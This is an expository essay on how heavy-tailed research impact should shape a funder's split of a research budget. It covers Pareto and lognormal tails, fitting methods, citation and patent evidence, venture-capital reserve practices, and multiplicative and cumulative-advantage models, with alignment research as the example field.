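# Heavy-tailed research impact and how to divide a research budget

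## Heavy tails, portfolios and the funder's choice

Most research projects lead to little, while a few produce results that a whole field goes on to use. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed, or fat-tailed, when extreme values are common enough to make up a large share of the total. Venture capital, the business of buying stakes in young companies, is known for a similar pattern, with a few start-ups earning most of the returns, and some grant-makers have applied the comparison to their own work. The funder Open Philanthropy adopted an approach called "hits-based giving". According to the online list *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'*, it expected a very small number of projects to produce much or most of its impact.

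Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It includes work on training methods, tests that catch unwanted behavior, and tools for examining a system's internal computations. A funder has a fixed budget and must choose how many projects to back, how unequally to divide the money, and whether to reserve some for projects that start well.

### The choice in numbers

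Suppose a foundation has $10 million and many proposals that each need at least $250,000. It could make forty equal grants, or it could concentrate the budget in fewer projects by making ten grants of $1 million. It could also stage its funding by making twenty grants of $250,000, waiting a year, and dividing the other $5 million among the five projects that look best. The $5 million is the foundation's reserve, and the later grants are follow-on funding.

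Suppose the foundation cannot tell good proposals from bad ones at the start, and one proposal in a hundred is exceptional. Forty grants then have a 33% chance of including at least one exceptional project, and ten grants have a 10% chance. But if a project's impact grows in proportion to its money, the two plans have the same expected impact, because both give exceptional projects $100,000 on average. The ten-grant plan succeeds less often but puts four times as much money into each success.

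The staged plan can do better than either, but only if the first year's results help identify the exceptional projects. If they did so perfectly, any exceptional project among the twenty would end up with $1.25 million, and the average sum reaching exceptional projects would rise to about $250,000. If they revealed nothing, the average would fall back to $100,000, and the foundation would have spent a year waiting. The assumption that impact is proportional to funding is also crude. A small team may not be able to spend a second million as well as the first, which favours spreading, while some projects need a minimum staff or amount of computing before they produce anything, which favours concentration.

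### Normal, lognormal and Pareto distributions

How much more an exceptional project is worth than an ordinary one depends on the distribution of impact. Three distributions come up often.

In a normal distribution, or bell curve, values cluster around the mean, and the standard deviation measures their typical distance from it (the variance is the standard deviation squared). Values far from the mean are rare. About one in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above it, and about one in 3.5 million lies more than five above it. Human height is roughly normally distributed. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman reports that the tallest adult man on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest American city had at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town.

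A quantity has a lognormal distribution when its logarithm has a normal one. Multiplying many independent factors together produces roughly this distribution. The log standard deviation, written σ, determines how unequal the values are. At σ = 1, a step of one standard deviation multiplies the value by about 2.7, and at σ = 2 by about 7.4. The mean and variance are always finite, but at σ = 2 the mean is more than seven times the median, and the standard deviation is more than seven times the mean.

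Under a Pareto distribution, or power law, the chance of exceeding x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest possible value and α is the tail index. A smaller tail index means a heavier tail. At α = 1.5, doubling the threshold divides the number of projects above it by about 2.8, however high the threshold already is. In a lognormal tail, each further doubling reduces the number by a larger factor than the one before. Real data rarely follow a power law over their whole range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, note that the law more often holds only above some minimum, and that analysts can rarely be certain it holds at all.

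A Pareto distribution has an infinite mean when α is 1 or less, and an infinite variance when α is 2 or less. If outcomes are sorted into bands, each covering values twice as large as the last, each band contributes 2^(1−α) times as much to the mean as the band below it. At α = 2 each band adds half as much as the previous one, so the mean is finite, but at α = 1 every band adds the same amount and the sum grows without limit. For the variance the multiplier is 2^(2−α), which reaches 1 at α = 2.

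An infinite mean is a property of a model, and no real project has an infinite payoff. Any finite set of results also has a finite average, as Newman points out. In practice, an infinite mean implies that the average of past results is a poor guide to the next set, because it jumps whenever a new record arrives. Suppose the tail index is exactly 1, the smallest project is worth one unit, and project values are capped at some ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000 units the average project is worth 7.9 units, and with a ceiling of a million it is worth 14.8. The average is finite in both cases, but it depends on a ceiling that nobody has observed.

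Data also cannot settle whether an infinite-mean model is the true one. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) acknowledges this about its own examples, two real datasets that such models fit better than finite-mean models did. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, argue that analysts who cannot rule out an infinite mean should be very careful with classical methods, because many familiar results fail when the mean is infinite and some reverse.

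Authors also differ over where "heavy-tailed" begins. The *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* lists eight definitions that do not all cover the same distributions. One requires infinite variance, which excludes every lognormal. Another, the "catastrophe principle", requires that when the total of several independent draws is extremely large, the cause is almost certainly a single extremely large draw. Lognormal distributions meet this condition, which is close to what funders mean by hits.

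### Tail index and density exponent

Many empirical papers, including those by Newman and by Clauset and colleagues, use α for the density exponent instead of the tail index. The density exponent describes how quickly the probability density falls as x grows, while the tail index describes how quickly the chance of exceeding x falls. Adding up the density over everything above x raises the power by one, so the density exponent equals the tail index plus 1. A reader therefore has to subtract 1 from the density exponent before applying the thresholds above.

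It is easy to mistake the density exponent for the tail index, and doing so changes the conclusion. A density exponent of 2.5 means a tail index of 1.5, so the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. Someone who took 2.5 for the tail index would conclude that the variance was finite. Clauset and colleagues describe density exponents between 2 and 3 as typical. These correspond to tail indices between 1 and 2, where the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. Newman's estimated density exponent for citations to scientific papers, 3.04, gives a tail index of 2.04, just above the threshold of 2 for finite variance.

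### How much the top 1% holds

The share of total impact held by the best projects is more useful to a funder than the name of the distribution. For a Pareto distribution with a tail index α above 1, the top fraction P of projects holds P^(1−1/α) of the total, so the top 1% holds 0.01^(1−1/α). Newman derives this formula in terms of the density exponent. For a lognormal distribution, the top 1% holds a share equal to the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below σ − 2.33.

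| Distribution | Share of the top 1% | Share of the top 0.1% | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, tail index 3 | 5% | 1% | 1.2 |
| Pareto, tail index 2 | 10% | 3% | 1.4 |
| Pareto, tail index 1.5 | 22% | 10% | 1.9 |
| Pareto, tail index 1.1 | 66% | 53% | 5.9 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 2% | 1.6 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 14% | 7.4 |

A lognormal with σ = 1 and a Pareto with a tail index of 2 give the top 1% almost the same share of the total, although the lognormal has finite variance and the Pareto has infinite variance. A lognormal with σ = 2 is much more unequal than a Pareto with a tail index of 1.5. Showing that research impact is lognormal, or that it follows a power law, therefore does not establish how unequal it is, because inequality depends at least as much on the parameter as on the family.

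The choice of distribution family starts to matter further out in the tail. Under the popular "80/20 rule", the top fifth of projects holds four fifths of the value. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.16 and a lognormal with σ of about 1.68 both fit this rule, but the top 1% of projects holds 53% of the value under the Pareto and 26% under the lognormal.

Small errors in the tail index have large effects too. Newman generated a million random numbers from a distribution with a tail index of 1.5, then estimated the index by a common method, fitting a straight line to a histogram with logarithmic axes. He got 1.26. That estimate implies that the top 1% holds 39% of the total, while the true index implies 22%.

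These shares describe a very large population of projects, but a funder backs a few dozen. For a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the typical size of the largest result among n projects grows in proportion to n^(1/α). Backing ten times as many projects therefore makes the typical best result about 4.6 times as large at a tail index of 1.5, and about eight times as large at 1.1. A small portfolio will usually miss the far tail, so its average result will usually fall short of the theoretical mean.

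### Mean-variance analysis

Investors already have a standard method for dividing a budget, the mean-variance analysis that Markowitz introduced in *Portfolio Selection* (1952). He rejected the rule that an investor should simply maximise expected return, because under that rule no diversified portfolio is better than putting the whole budget into the security with the highest expected return. Instead, he treated expected return as desirable and variance as undesirable. The investor estimates the expected return and variance of each security, and the covariance of each pair (how far the two tend to rise and fall together). The investor then chooses only among efficient portfolios, which have the lowest variance available for their expected return and the highest expected return available for their variance. Spreading money helps most when the holdings do not fail together, so sixty railway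 securities protect an investor less well than the same sum spread across railways, utilities, mining and manufacturing. If n independent projects have equal variance and receive equal grants, the variance of the average return is one project's variance divided by n. Markowitz thought his rule a better guide to "investment" than to "speculative" behaviour, and a research funder who hopes for one rare, very large success somewhat resembles a speculator. The method also requires a finite variance, which a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 or less does not have.

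### Follow-on funding and reserves

Mean-variance analysis in this simple form divides the budget only once. Venture funds divide theirs in stages, and Union Square Ventures (USV) is a well-documented example. In *Reserves* (2017), a post on the blog AVC, USV partner Fred Wilson describes how the firm planned its funds, beginning with a first fund of $125 million. USV generally raised a new fund once it had invested about half of the current one, and kept the rest for companies it already partly owned, mainly to protect its ownership. When a company sells new shares, any existing owner who buys none ends up with a smaller fraction of the company, which investors call dilution. A fund with 15% of a company will therefore usually want to buy 15% of the new shares, its pro-rata share.

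Wilson's rule of thumb was that a venture firm that had put $3 million into a company probably had another $3 million in reserve for it, and at most $6 million. At $3 million a company, half of a $125 million fund pays for about twenty first investments, and the whole fund, leaving fees aside, would pay for about forty. To choose the number of companies, USV simulated all the future financing rounds it could foresee, with an estimated timing, size and probability for each, and made sure it had a 95% chance of being able to join them all. It updated the simulation each quarter as its companies rose and fell, and returned money reserved for failed companies to the pool. USV's ordinary reserves thus supported the whole portfolio, while extra money for its most successful companies, which went on to raise very large rounds, came mostly from two separate "Opportunity Funds".

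Other investors use reserves mainly to put more into winners, and some have turned against the practice. Walk (2026), in *I've Changed My Mind*, recalls that early-stage funds conventionally held back 20–50% of their capital when he helped start the venture firm Homebrew in 2012 and 2013. He now argues that funds of $100 million or less should hold back almost nothing. Second rounds often come weeks or months after the first, he writes, so an investor has little evidence for telling a true outlier from a company that merely started quickly. Newer and larger investors also bid up the price of the most promising companies and crowd out early backers. He would make every follow-on investment compete with new companies for the same money, and would put much more into a company only when the fund believes in it far more than the market does.

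Wilson took the opposite view in the comments under the AVC post, arguing that a fund of any size needs reserves to avoid dilution on its best investments. Both men argue from experience, and neither gives figures for returns. Walk goes further and dismisses the historical data as incomplete and out of date. Their disagreement about dilution doesn't apply to research funding, since a grant buys no shares, but their disagreement about information does. A foundation that holds back half its budget makes about half as many first grants, and it benefits only if the projects' early results are informative enough about which of them will matter.

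## Publication records: are citations lognormal or a power law?

A funder who wants to know how unequal research results are can start with citations, because databases record them for millions of papers. Researchers agree that the counts are very unequal, but they disagree about whether the upper tail, which contains the most cited papers, is lognormal or follows a power law. A power-law tail may have infinite variance.

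*How Popular is Your Paper* (Redner, 1998) counted the citations that 783,339 papers published in 1981 had received by June 1997. About 47% had none, 81% had ten or fewer, and 64 papers had more than 1,000. The 2,103 papers with more than 200 citations, 0.27% of the sample, received at least 8% of the 6.7 million citations.

No single formula fitted the whole range, so Redner looked at the most-cited papers separately. He ranked the papers from most to least cited and plotted citations against rank on logarithmic axes (a Zipf plot). From the first paper down to about the 12,000th, which had about 85 citations, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of −0.48. If the number of papers with more than x citations falls as x^(−α), the citations of the kth paper fall as k^(−1/α), so this slope gives a tail index α of 2.08, or a density exponent of 3.08.

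Redner also fitted straight lines to the histogram of the same citation counts and got density exponents of 2.6 to 2.8, or tail indices of 1.6 to 1.8. The histogram thus implies an infinite variance, whereas the Zipf plot implies a finite one. He concluded that the density exponent was close to 3, the value at which the variance becomes infinite. He warned that the choice of fitting range was subjective and that chance fluctuations dominated the counts above about 500.

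### Why a straight line proves little

On logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line and a lognormal is a parabola, but a wide lognormal bends so slowly that a long stretch of it looks straight. At citation count x, a lognormal has the same slope as a power law with density exponent 1 + (ln x − μ)/σ², where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. Each tenfold increase in x therefore raises the apparent exponent by 2.3/σ². When σ = 1, the exponent rises by 2.3, which a careful reader of the plot would notice. When σ = 2, it rises by only about 0.6, which the scatter among the few most-cited papers can hide.

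Clauset and colleagues drew 100 numbers each from a power law, a lognormal, and an exponential distribution, whose tail is much thinner than those of the other two. On logarithmic axes, all three samples looked roughly straight. A high r², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, is no better evidence of a power law, because a lognormal can stay close to one over many orders of magnitude.

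The slope can also be badly wrong, as in Newman's simulation described earlier. Clauset and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from a power law with a tail index of 1.5, and straight-line fits to the histogram gave indices between 0.2 and 0.5. Those fits imply an infinite mean, although the true mean is finite, and the calculated errors were too small to reveal the mistake. Fits to a ranked list, the kind of plot Redner relied on, gave about 1.5 and 1.6.

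### How to fit a tail

The procedure that Clauset and colleagues proposed instead has become a common standard for this question. It has four steps.

1. Choose the cut-off, the count above which the power law is supposed to hold. The analyst tries each possible cut-off, fits a power law to the papers above it, and finds the largest gap between the fitted and the actual cumulative distribution (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance). The analyst then keeps the cut-off with the smallest gap. A cut-off that is too low lets in papers that do not follow the law, and one that is too high throws away good data.
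2. Estimate the tail index by maximum likelihood, which means taking the value that makes the observed data most probable. For continuous data the estimate is n / Σ ln(xᵢ/x_min), where x_min is the cut-off, n is the number of observations above it, and the sum runs over those observations. Citations are whole numbers, so the exact formula differs slightly.
3. Test the fit. The analyst generates a thousand or more artificial datasets from the fitted law, fits each one afresh, and records its Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that lie further from their own fitted law than the real data do. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less.
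4. Compare the power law with its rivals. The analyst calculates how probable the same tail is under a power law and under, say, a lognormal, and checks whether the ratio is too large to be a matter of chance.

The standard error of the estimate is roughly the tail index divided by √n. With 100 papers above the cut-off and an estimated index of 2.2, the standard error is 0.22, so the analyst cannot tell whether the variance is finite. A high p-value is also weak evidence for a power law when the sample is small. In tests with 100 observations or fewer, lognormal and exponential samples usually passed as power laws.

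Clauset and colleagues applied these methods to the 415,229 papers in Redner's data that had at least one citation. They estimated a cut-off of 160 citations, which left only about 3,500 papers in the tail. The density exponent was 3.16 (standard error 0.06), so the tail index was 2.16. Other studies had reported density exponents of 2.9 and 2.5 for the same data, which would mean an infinite variance. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.20, but the comparison with the lognormal favoured neither distribution. Clauset and colleagues concluded that the two are extremely hard to tell apart without a very large sample. As in the 80/20 example, the choice between them still matters for anyone who extrapolates beyond the observed papers.

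### Journals, disciplines and fields

The best evidence for the lognormal comes from single journals. *Statistical validation of a global model for the distribution of the ultimate number of citations* (Stringer, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2010) tested 2,184 journals in Web of Science against a discrete (whole-number) lognormal. Only 30 were inconsistent with it, at a threshold that limits mistaken rejections to about 5% of all rejections. *The Distribution of the Asymptotic Number of Citations to Sets of Publications* applied the same model to the papers of 1,283 researchers and rejected it for 2.88% of them. These tests cover the whole range of citation counts, where most papers are ordinary, and a single journal or researcher has few papers in the far tail. A distribution that was lognormal in the middle and heavier at the top could therefore easily pass.

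Golosovsky and Solomon (2012), in *Runaway events dominate the heavy tail of citation distributions*, got a different result from a much larger sample of 418,438 physics papers from 1980 to 1989, with citations counted up to 2008. The lognormal fitted poorly. A discrete power law with a density exponent of 3.15 (a tail index of 2.15) fitted 99.955% of the papers. The remainder, fewer than 200, had even more citations than the power law predicted. Golosovsky and Solomon called such papers runaways and put the start of the runaway range at 1,000 to 1,500 citations.

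The estimate of 2.15 depends on the form of the fitted curve. A straight-line fit to the same papers between 100 and 1,200 citations, reported in a supplement to *Power-law citation distributions are not scale-free* (Golosovsky, 2017), gives a tail index of 1.98. The two figures are close, but the variance is finite at 2.15 and infinite at 1.98.

Brzezinski (2015), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, ran the full four-step procedure on 2.2 million articles published between 1998 and 2002 and indexed in Scopus, an alternative to Web of Science. He counted five years of citations to each article. He rejected the power law in 13 of 27 fields, including medicine, economics, mathematics and computer science. A power law with an exponential cut-off, whose tail eventually drops away faster, fitted significantly better than the pure power law in 12 of those 13 fields, and the lognormal did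 in 10.

In the 14 fields where the power law was not rejected, density exponents ran from 3.24 to 4.69, so the tail indices were between 2.24 and 3.69. In most of these fields the fitted law covered less than 1% of the papers, and it usually could not be distinguished from a lognormal. The pure power law looked like the best model only in physics and astronomy, which may be why the physicists who studied physics papers were so convinced of it.

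Brzezinski also summarises earlier work by Albarrán, Ruiz-Castillo and colleagues on 3.9 million Web of Science articles from the same years. They could not reject the power law in 17 of 22 fields and 140 of 219 sub-fields. Most of their density exponents were above 3.5, which puts the tail index above 2.5. On average, the power law covered about 2% of the articles in a field, and those articles received about 13.5% of its citations.

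Mike Thelwall, who studies citation statistics, fitted a lognormal and a modified power law to whole distributions, including the rarely cited papers that a tail fit discards. Both failed in most of the subjects he examined. Tests on very large samples detect even trivial departures from a formula, so a formula that fails may still be useful. Still, the failures suggest that citations may not follow either distribution exactly.

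Computer science, the field closest to AI alignment research, had the heaviest estimated tail in Brzezinski's data, with a density exponent of 2.78 and a tail index of 1.78. But the power law failed the test, and the lognormal fitted better. He also counted only items that Scopus classes as articles, although computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied conference papers in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, using 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. But they judge their power-law fits by R², with values of about 0.8, so their results cannot determine the shape of the tail.

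Other recent work has not settled the dispute. *Modeling citation concentration through a mixture of Leimkuhler curves* (2024) still treats a straight line on logarithmic axes as the sign of a power law. *Fractional stochastic model of citation dynamics with memory and volatility* (2025) models the lognormal and the power law as opposite ends of a range, with real citation distributions often falling between them.

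### Mixing fields and years

Part of the disagreement arises because some samples pool papers from different fields, which widens the distribution even if the spread within each field stays the same. Suppose citations are lognormal with σ = 1.1 in every field, which is within the range of earlier lognormal fits. Suppose also that the typical count varies between fields lognormally, with σ = 0.8. The variances of the logarithms add, so the pooled distribution is lognormal with σ = √(1.21 + 0.64), or 1.36. The top 1% of papers then receives 17% of all citations, compared with 11% within any one field.

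Citation rates differ widely between fields. In Brzezinski's data, the average paper had 1.3 citations after five years in arts and humanities and 7.3 in the health professions. When he pooled all fields, the fitted cut-off was 186 citations. No paper in arts and humanities, decision sciences, dentistry or veterinary science had that many, so the "all sciences" tail describes only the fields where authors cite heavily. The pooled result was also fragile, since the power law narrowly failed the test (p = 0.076), whereas the corresponding Web of Science sample had passed easily (p = 0.85).

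Journals show the same effect. Stringer and colleagues found 30 journals whose citations were inconsistent with a lognormal, with large multidisciplinary journals over-represented among them, and concluded that citations within a single discipline are lognormal. A funder choosing among alignment projects mostly needs to know the spread within one field, which figures for all of science probably overstate.

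The age of the papers matters at least as much. Golosovsky followed 40,195 physics papers, 6,313 mathematics papers and 3,043 economics papers, all from 1984, for about 25 years. In the early years a lognormal and a power law fitted equally well, and the density exponent was 4 to 5 (a tail index of 3 to 4). The exponent then fell and was still falling after 25 years. His simulation of the physics papers, which matched the measured distributions well, gave later density exponents between 2 and 3 (a tail index of 1 to 2), which imply infinite variance. He judged the power law superior for the later years mainly because the plotted tail looked straight, which is a weaker test than a likelihood comparison.

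The exponent falls because ordinary papers stop collecting citations while the top papers continue to. In physics, the citation rate of an ordinary paper decays with a time constant of 4.6 years. Physics papers with more than about 760 citations showed no sign of this decay, and the thresholds were 113 in economics and 55 in mathematics. Twenty-five years after publication, the most cited 1% of the physics papers received 44% of that year's new citations, which is larger than their share of total citations. They did not dominate in this way during the first five years.

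A true power law is "scale-free", meaning its shape looks the same at any magnification. Golosovsky denies that citations are scale-free because papers start to behave differently at a certain threshold, and that threshold is a scale. It is more useful for a funder to know that the tail index depends on when the counting stops. Brzezinski counted citations over five years, while Redner's papers had been in print for about sixteen, which may be one reason Brzezinski's tails look thinner.

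### What the estimates imply for the mean and variance

| Study | Papers | Density exponent | Tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redner, Zipf plot | 783,339, all fields, 1981 | 3.08 | 2.08 |
| Redner, histogram | the same papers | 2.6–2.8 | 1.6–1.8 |
| Clauset and colleagues | the 415,229 of these with citations | 3.16 | 2.16 |
| Golosovsky and Solomon | 418,438, physics, 1980–1989 | 3.15 | 2.15 |
| Brzezinski, 14 fields that passed | Scopus, 1998–2002, five-year counts | 3.24–4.69 | 2.24–3.69 |
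| Golosovsky, early years | 1984 papers in three fields | 4–5 | 3–4 |
| Golosovsky, later years, simulated | 40,195, physics, 1984 | 2–3 | 1–2 |

Every tail index in the table is above 1, so the evidence points to a finite mean. Most are above 2, which makes the variance finite as well, and the lognormal fits lead to the same conclusion. The exceptions are the simulated case, where the index is between 1 and 2, Redner's histogram fits, which used a method known to give misleading results, and Golosovsky's figures for old papers, which are harder to dismiss.

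A finite variance can still be very hard to estimate. Redner tabulated citations to *Physical Review D*, a physics journal, by year of publication. The 1,222 papers from 1986 averaged 11.8 citations and the 1,560 papers from 1994 averaged 11.9, but the variance of the 1994 counts was more than six times as large. Most of the difference came from a single 1994 paper with 2,026 citations. It accounted for 11% of the citations to that year's papers and 84% of the sum of squared counts, on which the variance depends. A mean-variance analysis that relied on the 1986 papers would have badly underestimated the variance for 1994.

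### What citation counts leave out

A funder cares about the value of research, and citations have the same tail index as value only if the two are proportional. If a paper's value instead grows as its citations to the power k, the chance that its value exceeds v is the chance that its citations exceed v^(1/k). Value then has a tail index of α/k, where α is the tail index of citations. If α is 2.5, k = 2 gives value an index of 1.25 and an infinite variance, while k = 0.5 gives an index of 5 and a mild tail. Estimating k requires an independent measure of value as well as citation data.

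Researchers who model the link between citations and quality tend to assume its form. Stringer, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2008), in *Effectiveness of Journal Ranking Schemes as a Tool for Locating Information*, assumed that the "quality" of a journal's papers is normally distributed and that a paper's eventual citations are roughly ten to the power of its quality. They also allowed for outside influences, and in their example a small difference in these gives two papers of equal quality 794 and 1,258 citations. Such noise can make citations more unequal than the quality behind them. *Use of the journal impact factor for assessing individual articles* likewise draws the value of each article from a lognormal distribution, because articles of low or moderate value are probably much more common than very valuable ones. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a simulation, but it isn't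 evidence of how value is distributed.

Citation counts can also misallocate credit. The astronomer Simon Newcomb reported in 1881 that numbers in many tables begin with 1 far more often than with 9, and the physicist Frank Benford published the same regularity in 1938. It is usually named after Benford alone. Mir and Ausloos (2026), in *On (Newcomb-)Benford's law*, use the disparity in citations between the two papers as an example of how citation counts become biased. Since both papers describe essentially the same discovery, their citation counts cannot both be good measures of its value.

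Citation counts cannot go below zero, even when a paper does harm. A paper gains a citation when another author refutes it, and a mistaken result that misdirects a field for years may gain many. An alignment paper might contain a technique that helps developers build more dangerous systems, and every paper that used the technique would add to the alignment paper's count. A funder trying to reduce risk would want to count such work as negative. If serious harms are rare and large, the distribution of true impact has a second heavy tail on the negative side, which appears in citation data as success or not at all.

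Much useful work goes uncited. An engineer who adopts a published test or training method for a product often writes no paper about it, and authors stop citing the origin of methods that everyone knows. Some of the 368,110 uncited papers in Redner's sample may have been useful to somebody. Databases built around journals also miss much alignment research, which often appears on forums and company websites. The people best placed to apply it work at a few AI developers, so its most important use could happen inside a company and never be cited.

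## Patents, profits and researchers: other measures, and why outcomes are so unequal

Financial records measure how much a result was worth to somebody, which citation counts miss. They cover only inventions that people could sell and leave out most of the benefit to everyone else, but we can still use them to check whether value is distributed as unequally as citations.

### Royalties, profits and share prices

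Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies (2000) compared eight data sets in *Uncertainty and the size distribution of rewards from innovation*. The largest came from asking the owners of 994 inventions what their patents were worth. The owners had applied for German patents in 1977 and paid renewal fees until the patents expired in 1995, so the sample leaves out patents that owners let lapse. The other sets covered patent royalties at Harvard and at six other American universities, venture capital investments, profits on new drugs, and the share values of technology companies that went public between 1983 and 1986.

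| Data | Observations | Share of the top 10% | Tail index, most valuable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents of German origin | 772 | 88% | 0.87 |
| Patents of US origin | 222 | 81–85% | 0.43 |
| Harvard patent licences | 118 | 84% | 0.71 |
| Six universities' licences, 1991–1994 | 350–466 a year | 92–93% | 0.61–0.65 |
| Start-ups, Venture Economics sample | 383 | 62% | 0.97 |
| Start-ups, Horsley Keogh sample | 670 | 59% | 0.90 |
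| Newly public technology companies, 1995 value | 110 | 62% | 0.82 |
| New drugs, 1970s | 98 | 55% | 1.22 |
| New drugs, 1980s | 66 | 48% | 1.36 |

In a lognormal distribution, the top tenth holds 48% of the total when the log standard deviation σ is about 1.2, and 88% when σ is about 2.5. At σ = 2.5, the mean is 23 times the median. The drug figures may understate the inequality because they are based on sales and assume the same profit margin for every drug.

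An investor who put $1,000 into each of the 110 public companies with usable price records would have had $534,580 at the end of 1995. Three companies, Adobe, Concord Computing and Amgen, accounted for 39% of it. The same money in the NASDAQ index would have grown to $501,908, so very unequal outcomes did not bring an unusually high average return.

Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, argued from these data that governments should not judge a technology programme a failure just because most of its projects fail, and that a programme must often support a sizeable number of projects to be fairly confident of a notable success. But they also found outcomes so skewed that the overall return on even a large portfolio remains quite variable.

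### Are these infinite-mean cases?

Ten of the twelve samples behind the table have a tail index below 1, which implies an infinite mean if the distribution is truly Pareto. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*, cite three studies of innovation as real-world examples of infinite-mean Pareto distributions: one by Scherer, Harhoff and Kukies, one by Silverberg and Verspagen, and one by Choi and Lee. The original studies only partly support that classification.

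Scherer and colleagues thought a lognormal distribution, which always has a finite mean, fitted most of their data best. On logarithmic axes, their full samples curved downwards, whereas a Pareto distribution would have given a straight line. Scherer (1996), in *The Size Distribution of Profits from Innovation*, had already judged the university royalties, drug profits and start-up returns closer to lognormal than to Pareto. The indices in the table come from straight lines fitted to roughly the top quarter of each sample, a method that performed badly in simulations by Newman and by Clauset and colleagues.

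A simulation by Scherer and colleagues shows how such a fit can mislead. They started 100 imaginary companies at $1,000 each and let them grow by an average of 1.03% a month, plus a random monthly error with a standard deviation of 18.6 percentage points. After ten years the top ten companies held 67% of the total value, and a straight line through the top 25 gave a tail index of 1.00. Yet a company's expected value after ten years was finite, at about $3,400. Larger random swings would have produced an even lower index.

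Silverberg and Verspagen (2004) make a stronger case for an infinite mean in *The size distribution of innovations revisited*. They estimated the tails with the Hill estimator, essentially the maximum-likelihood formula given earlier, and used the data to choose the cut-off. They found tail indices of 3 to 5 for patent citations and about 0.7 for financial returns, which included Harvard's licence revenues and inventors' own valuations from Dutch and British surveys. They concluded that the distributions look lognormal overall but have fatter tails, and that the variance and "possibly" the mean may not exist. This is more cautious than listing their result as an infinite-mean case suggests.

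If value grows as citations to the power k, as in the earlier example, their citation index of 3 to 5 and value index of 0.7 would require k to be between about 4 and 7. Doubling a patent's citations would then multiply its value by at least 19. More plausibly, much of a patent's value depends on things citations do not track, such as market size. Either way, citation data can greatly understate how unequal patent values are.

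Choi and Lee instead counted patents per firm, using about 1.1 million applications by some 94,000 American firms from 1976 to 2000. They found tail indices between 0.83 and 1.06 across six broad fields of technology, low enough to include on the list. But large firms file many patents partly because they employ many people, so the indices reflect firm size as well as research results. Choi and Lee also tested the power law against an exponential distribution, a weak alternative, so they did not rule out a lognormal.

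These studies make it reasonable to plan for outcomes that are much more unequal than citations within a field, though none of them establishes that the value of a single innovation has an infinite mean.

### Output per researcher

The number of papers per author is also very unequal. The statistician Alfred Lotka reported in 1926 that the number of authors with n papers falls roughly as 1/n², which means a density exponent of 2 and a tail index of 1. Such counts include both people who published once and left research and people who published for forty years.

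Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed evidence on how much performance differs between people in many kinds of work. In jobs such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% of workers produce 3% to 3.7% of the total. Differences are much larger in work such as science, writing and founding companies. Among authors on the *New York Times* bestseller list, the top 1% stay on the list more than 25 times as long as the median author.

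Readers of the review objected that these figures measure market success more than ability. Millions of people can read the same book, so almost nobody buys the tenth-best textbook, even if it is nearly as good as the best. Citations work similarly, since authors tend to cite the paper everyone else cites. Daniel agreed that he and Todd had used the word "performance" loosely, but replied that a funder who cares about effects on the world should count outcomes, whatever mixture of talent and luck produced them.

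That reply is right about what to value, but it is not enough to decide whom to fund. Suppose a famous scientist receives 1,000 more citations than a less famous one. If the funder backs the less famous scientist instead, the famous one may still read the work and build on it, and the field may lose very little. The citation gap would then greatly exaggerate what the funder gains by picking the famous scientist. The gap is a better guide when nobody else would have produced the famous scientist's result for many years.

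Another reader noted that even a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.1, whose top 1% hold only 1.3% of the total, can count as heavy-tailed. Daniel and Todd advised choosing the population and the measure to suit the decision.

### Many factors multiplied together

In 1957 the physicist William Shockley proposed that a researcher's output is the product of several abilities, such as finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result and writing it up. He listed eight. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight would produce 1.5⁸, or about 26, times as much. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum of many independent quantities is roughly normal, so output would be roughly lognormal.

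This explanation needs many factors, or very variable ones. Scherer and colleagues simulated a chain of only three, using success rates that the economist Edwin Mansfield had collected from 16 companies. On average, 57% of research projects met their technical goals, 65% of those reached the market, and 74% of those earned an adequate return. When the simulation drew a random value around each rate and multiplied the three together, the top tenth of firms received only 24% of the profits. The assumption that the factors are independent is also doubtful. The *Collection of existing material on 'impact being heavy-tailed'* cites Lyon's (2014) argument that the central limit theorem does not explain why normal distributions are so common, and the same criticism applies to lognormals.

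If the factors multiply, a funder gains most by fixing a project's worst weakness. Suppose a project scores 0.9 for the quality of its idea, 0.9 for its staff and 0.2 for its access to computing, and its output is the product, 0.162. Raising the computing score by 0.1 increases output by 50%, while raising either other score by 0.1 increases it by 11%. An alignment funder might then do better to pay for engineers or computing time for a promising team than to give the team a larger general grant. This assumes that the improvements cost about the same, and some weaknesses, such as a badly chosen problem, are hard to fix with money.

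### Cumulative advantage

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a different explanation in 1976, in which success breeds success. Suppose each new paper cites m earlier papers, choosing among them with probability proportional to their existing citations plus a constant a, so that uncited papers can be chosen too. A paper published when the literature contained s papers will have about a[(t/s)^(m/(m+a)) − 1] citations once it contains t papers. Since s is spread evenly between 0 and t, the share of papers with more than k citations is (1 + k/a)^−(1+a/m). For large k this is a power law with a tail index of 1 + a/m, which is always above 1 and equals 2 when a = m.

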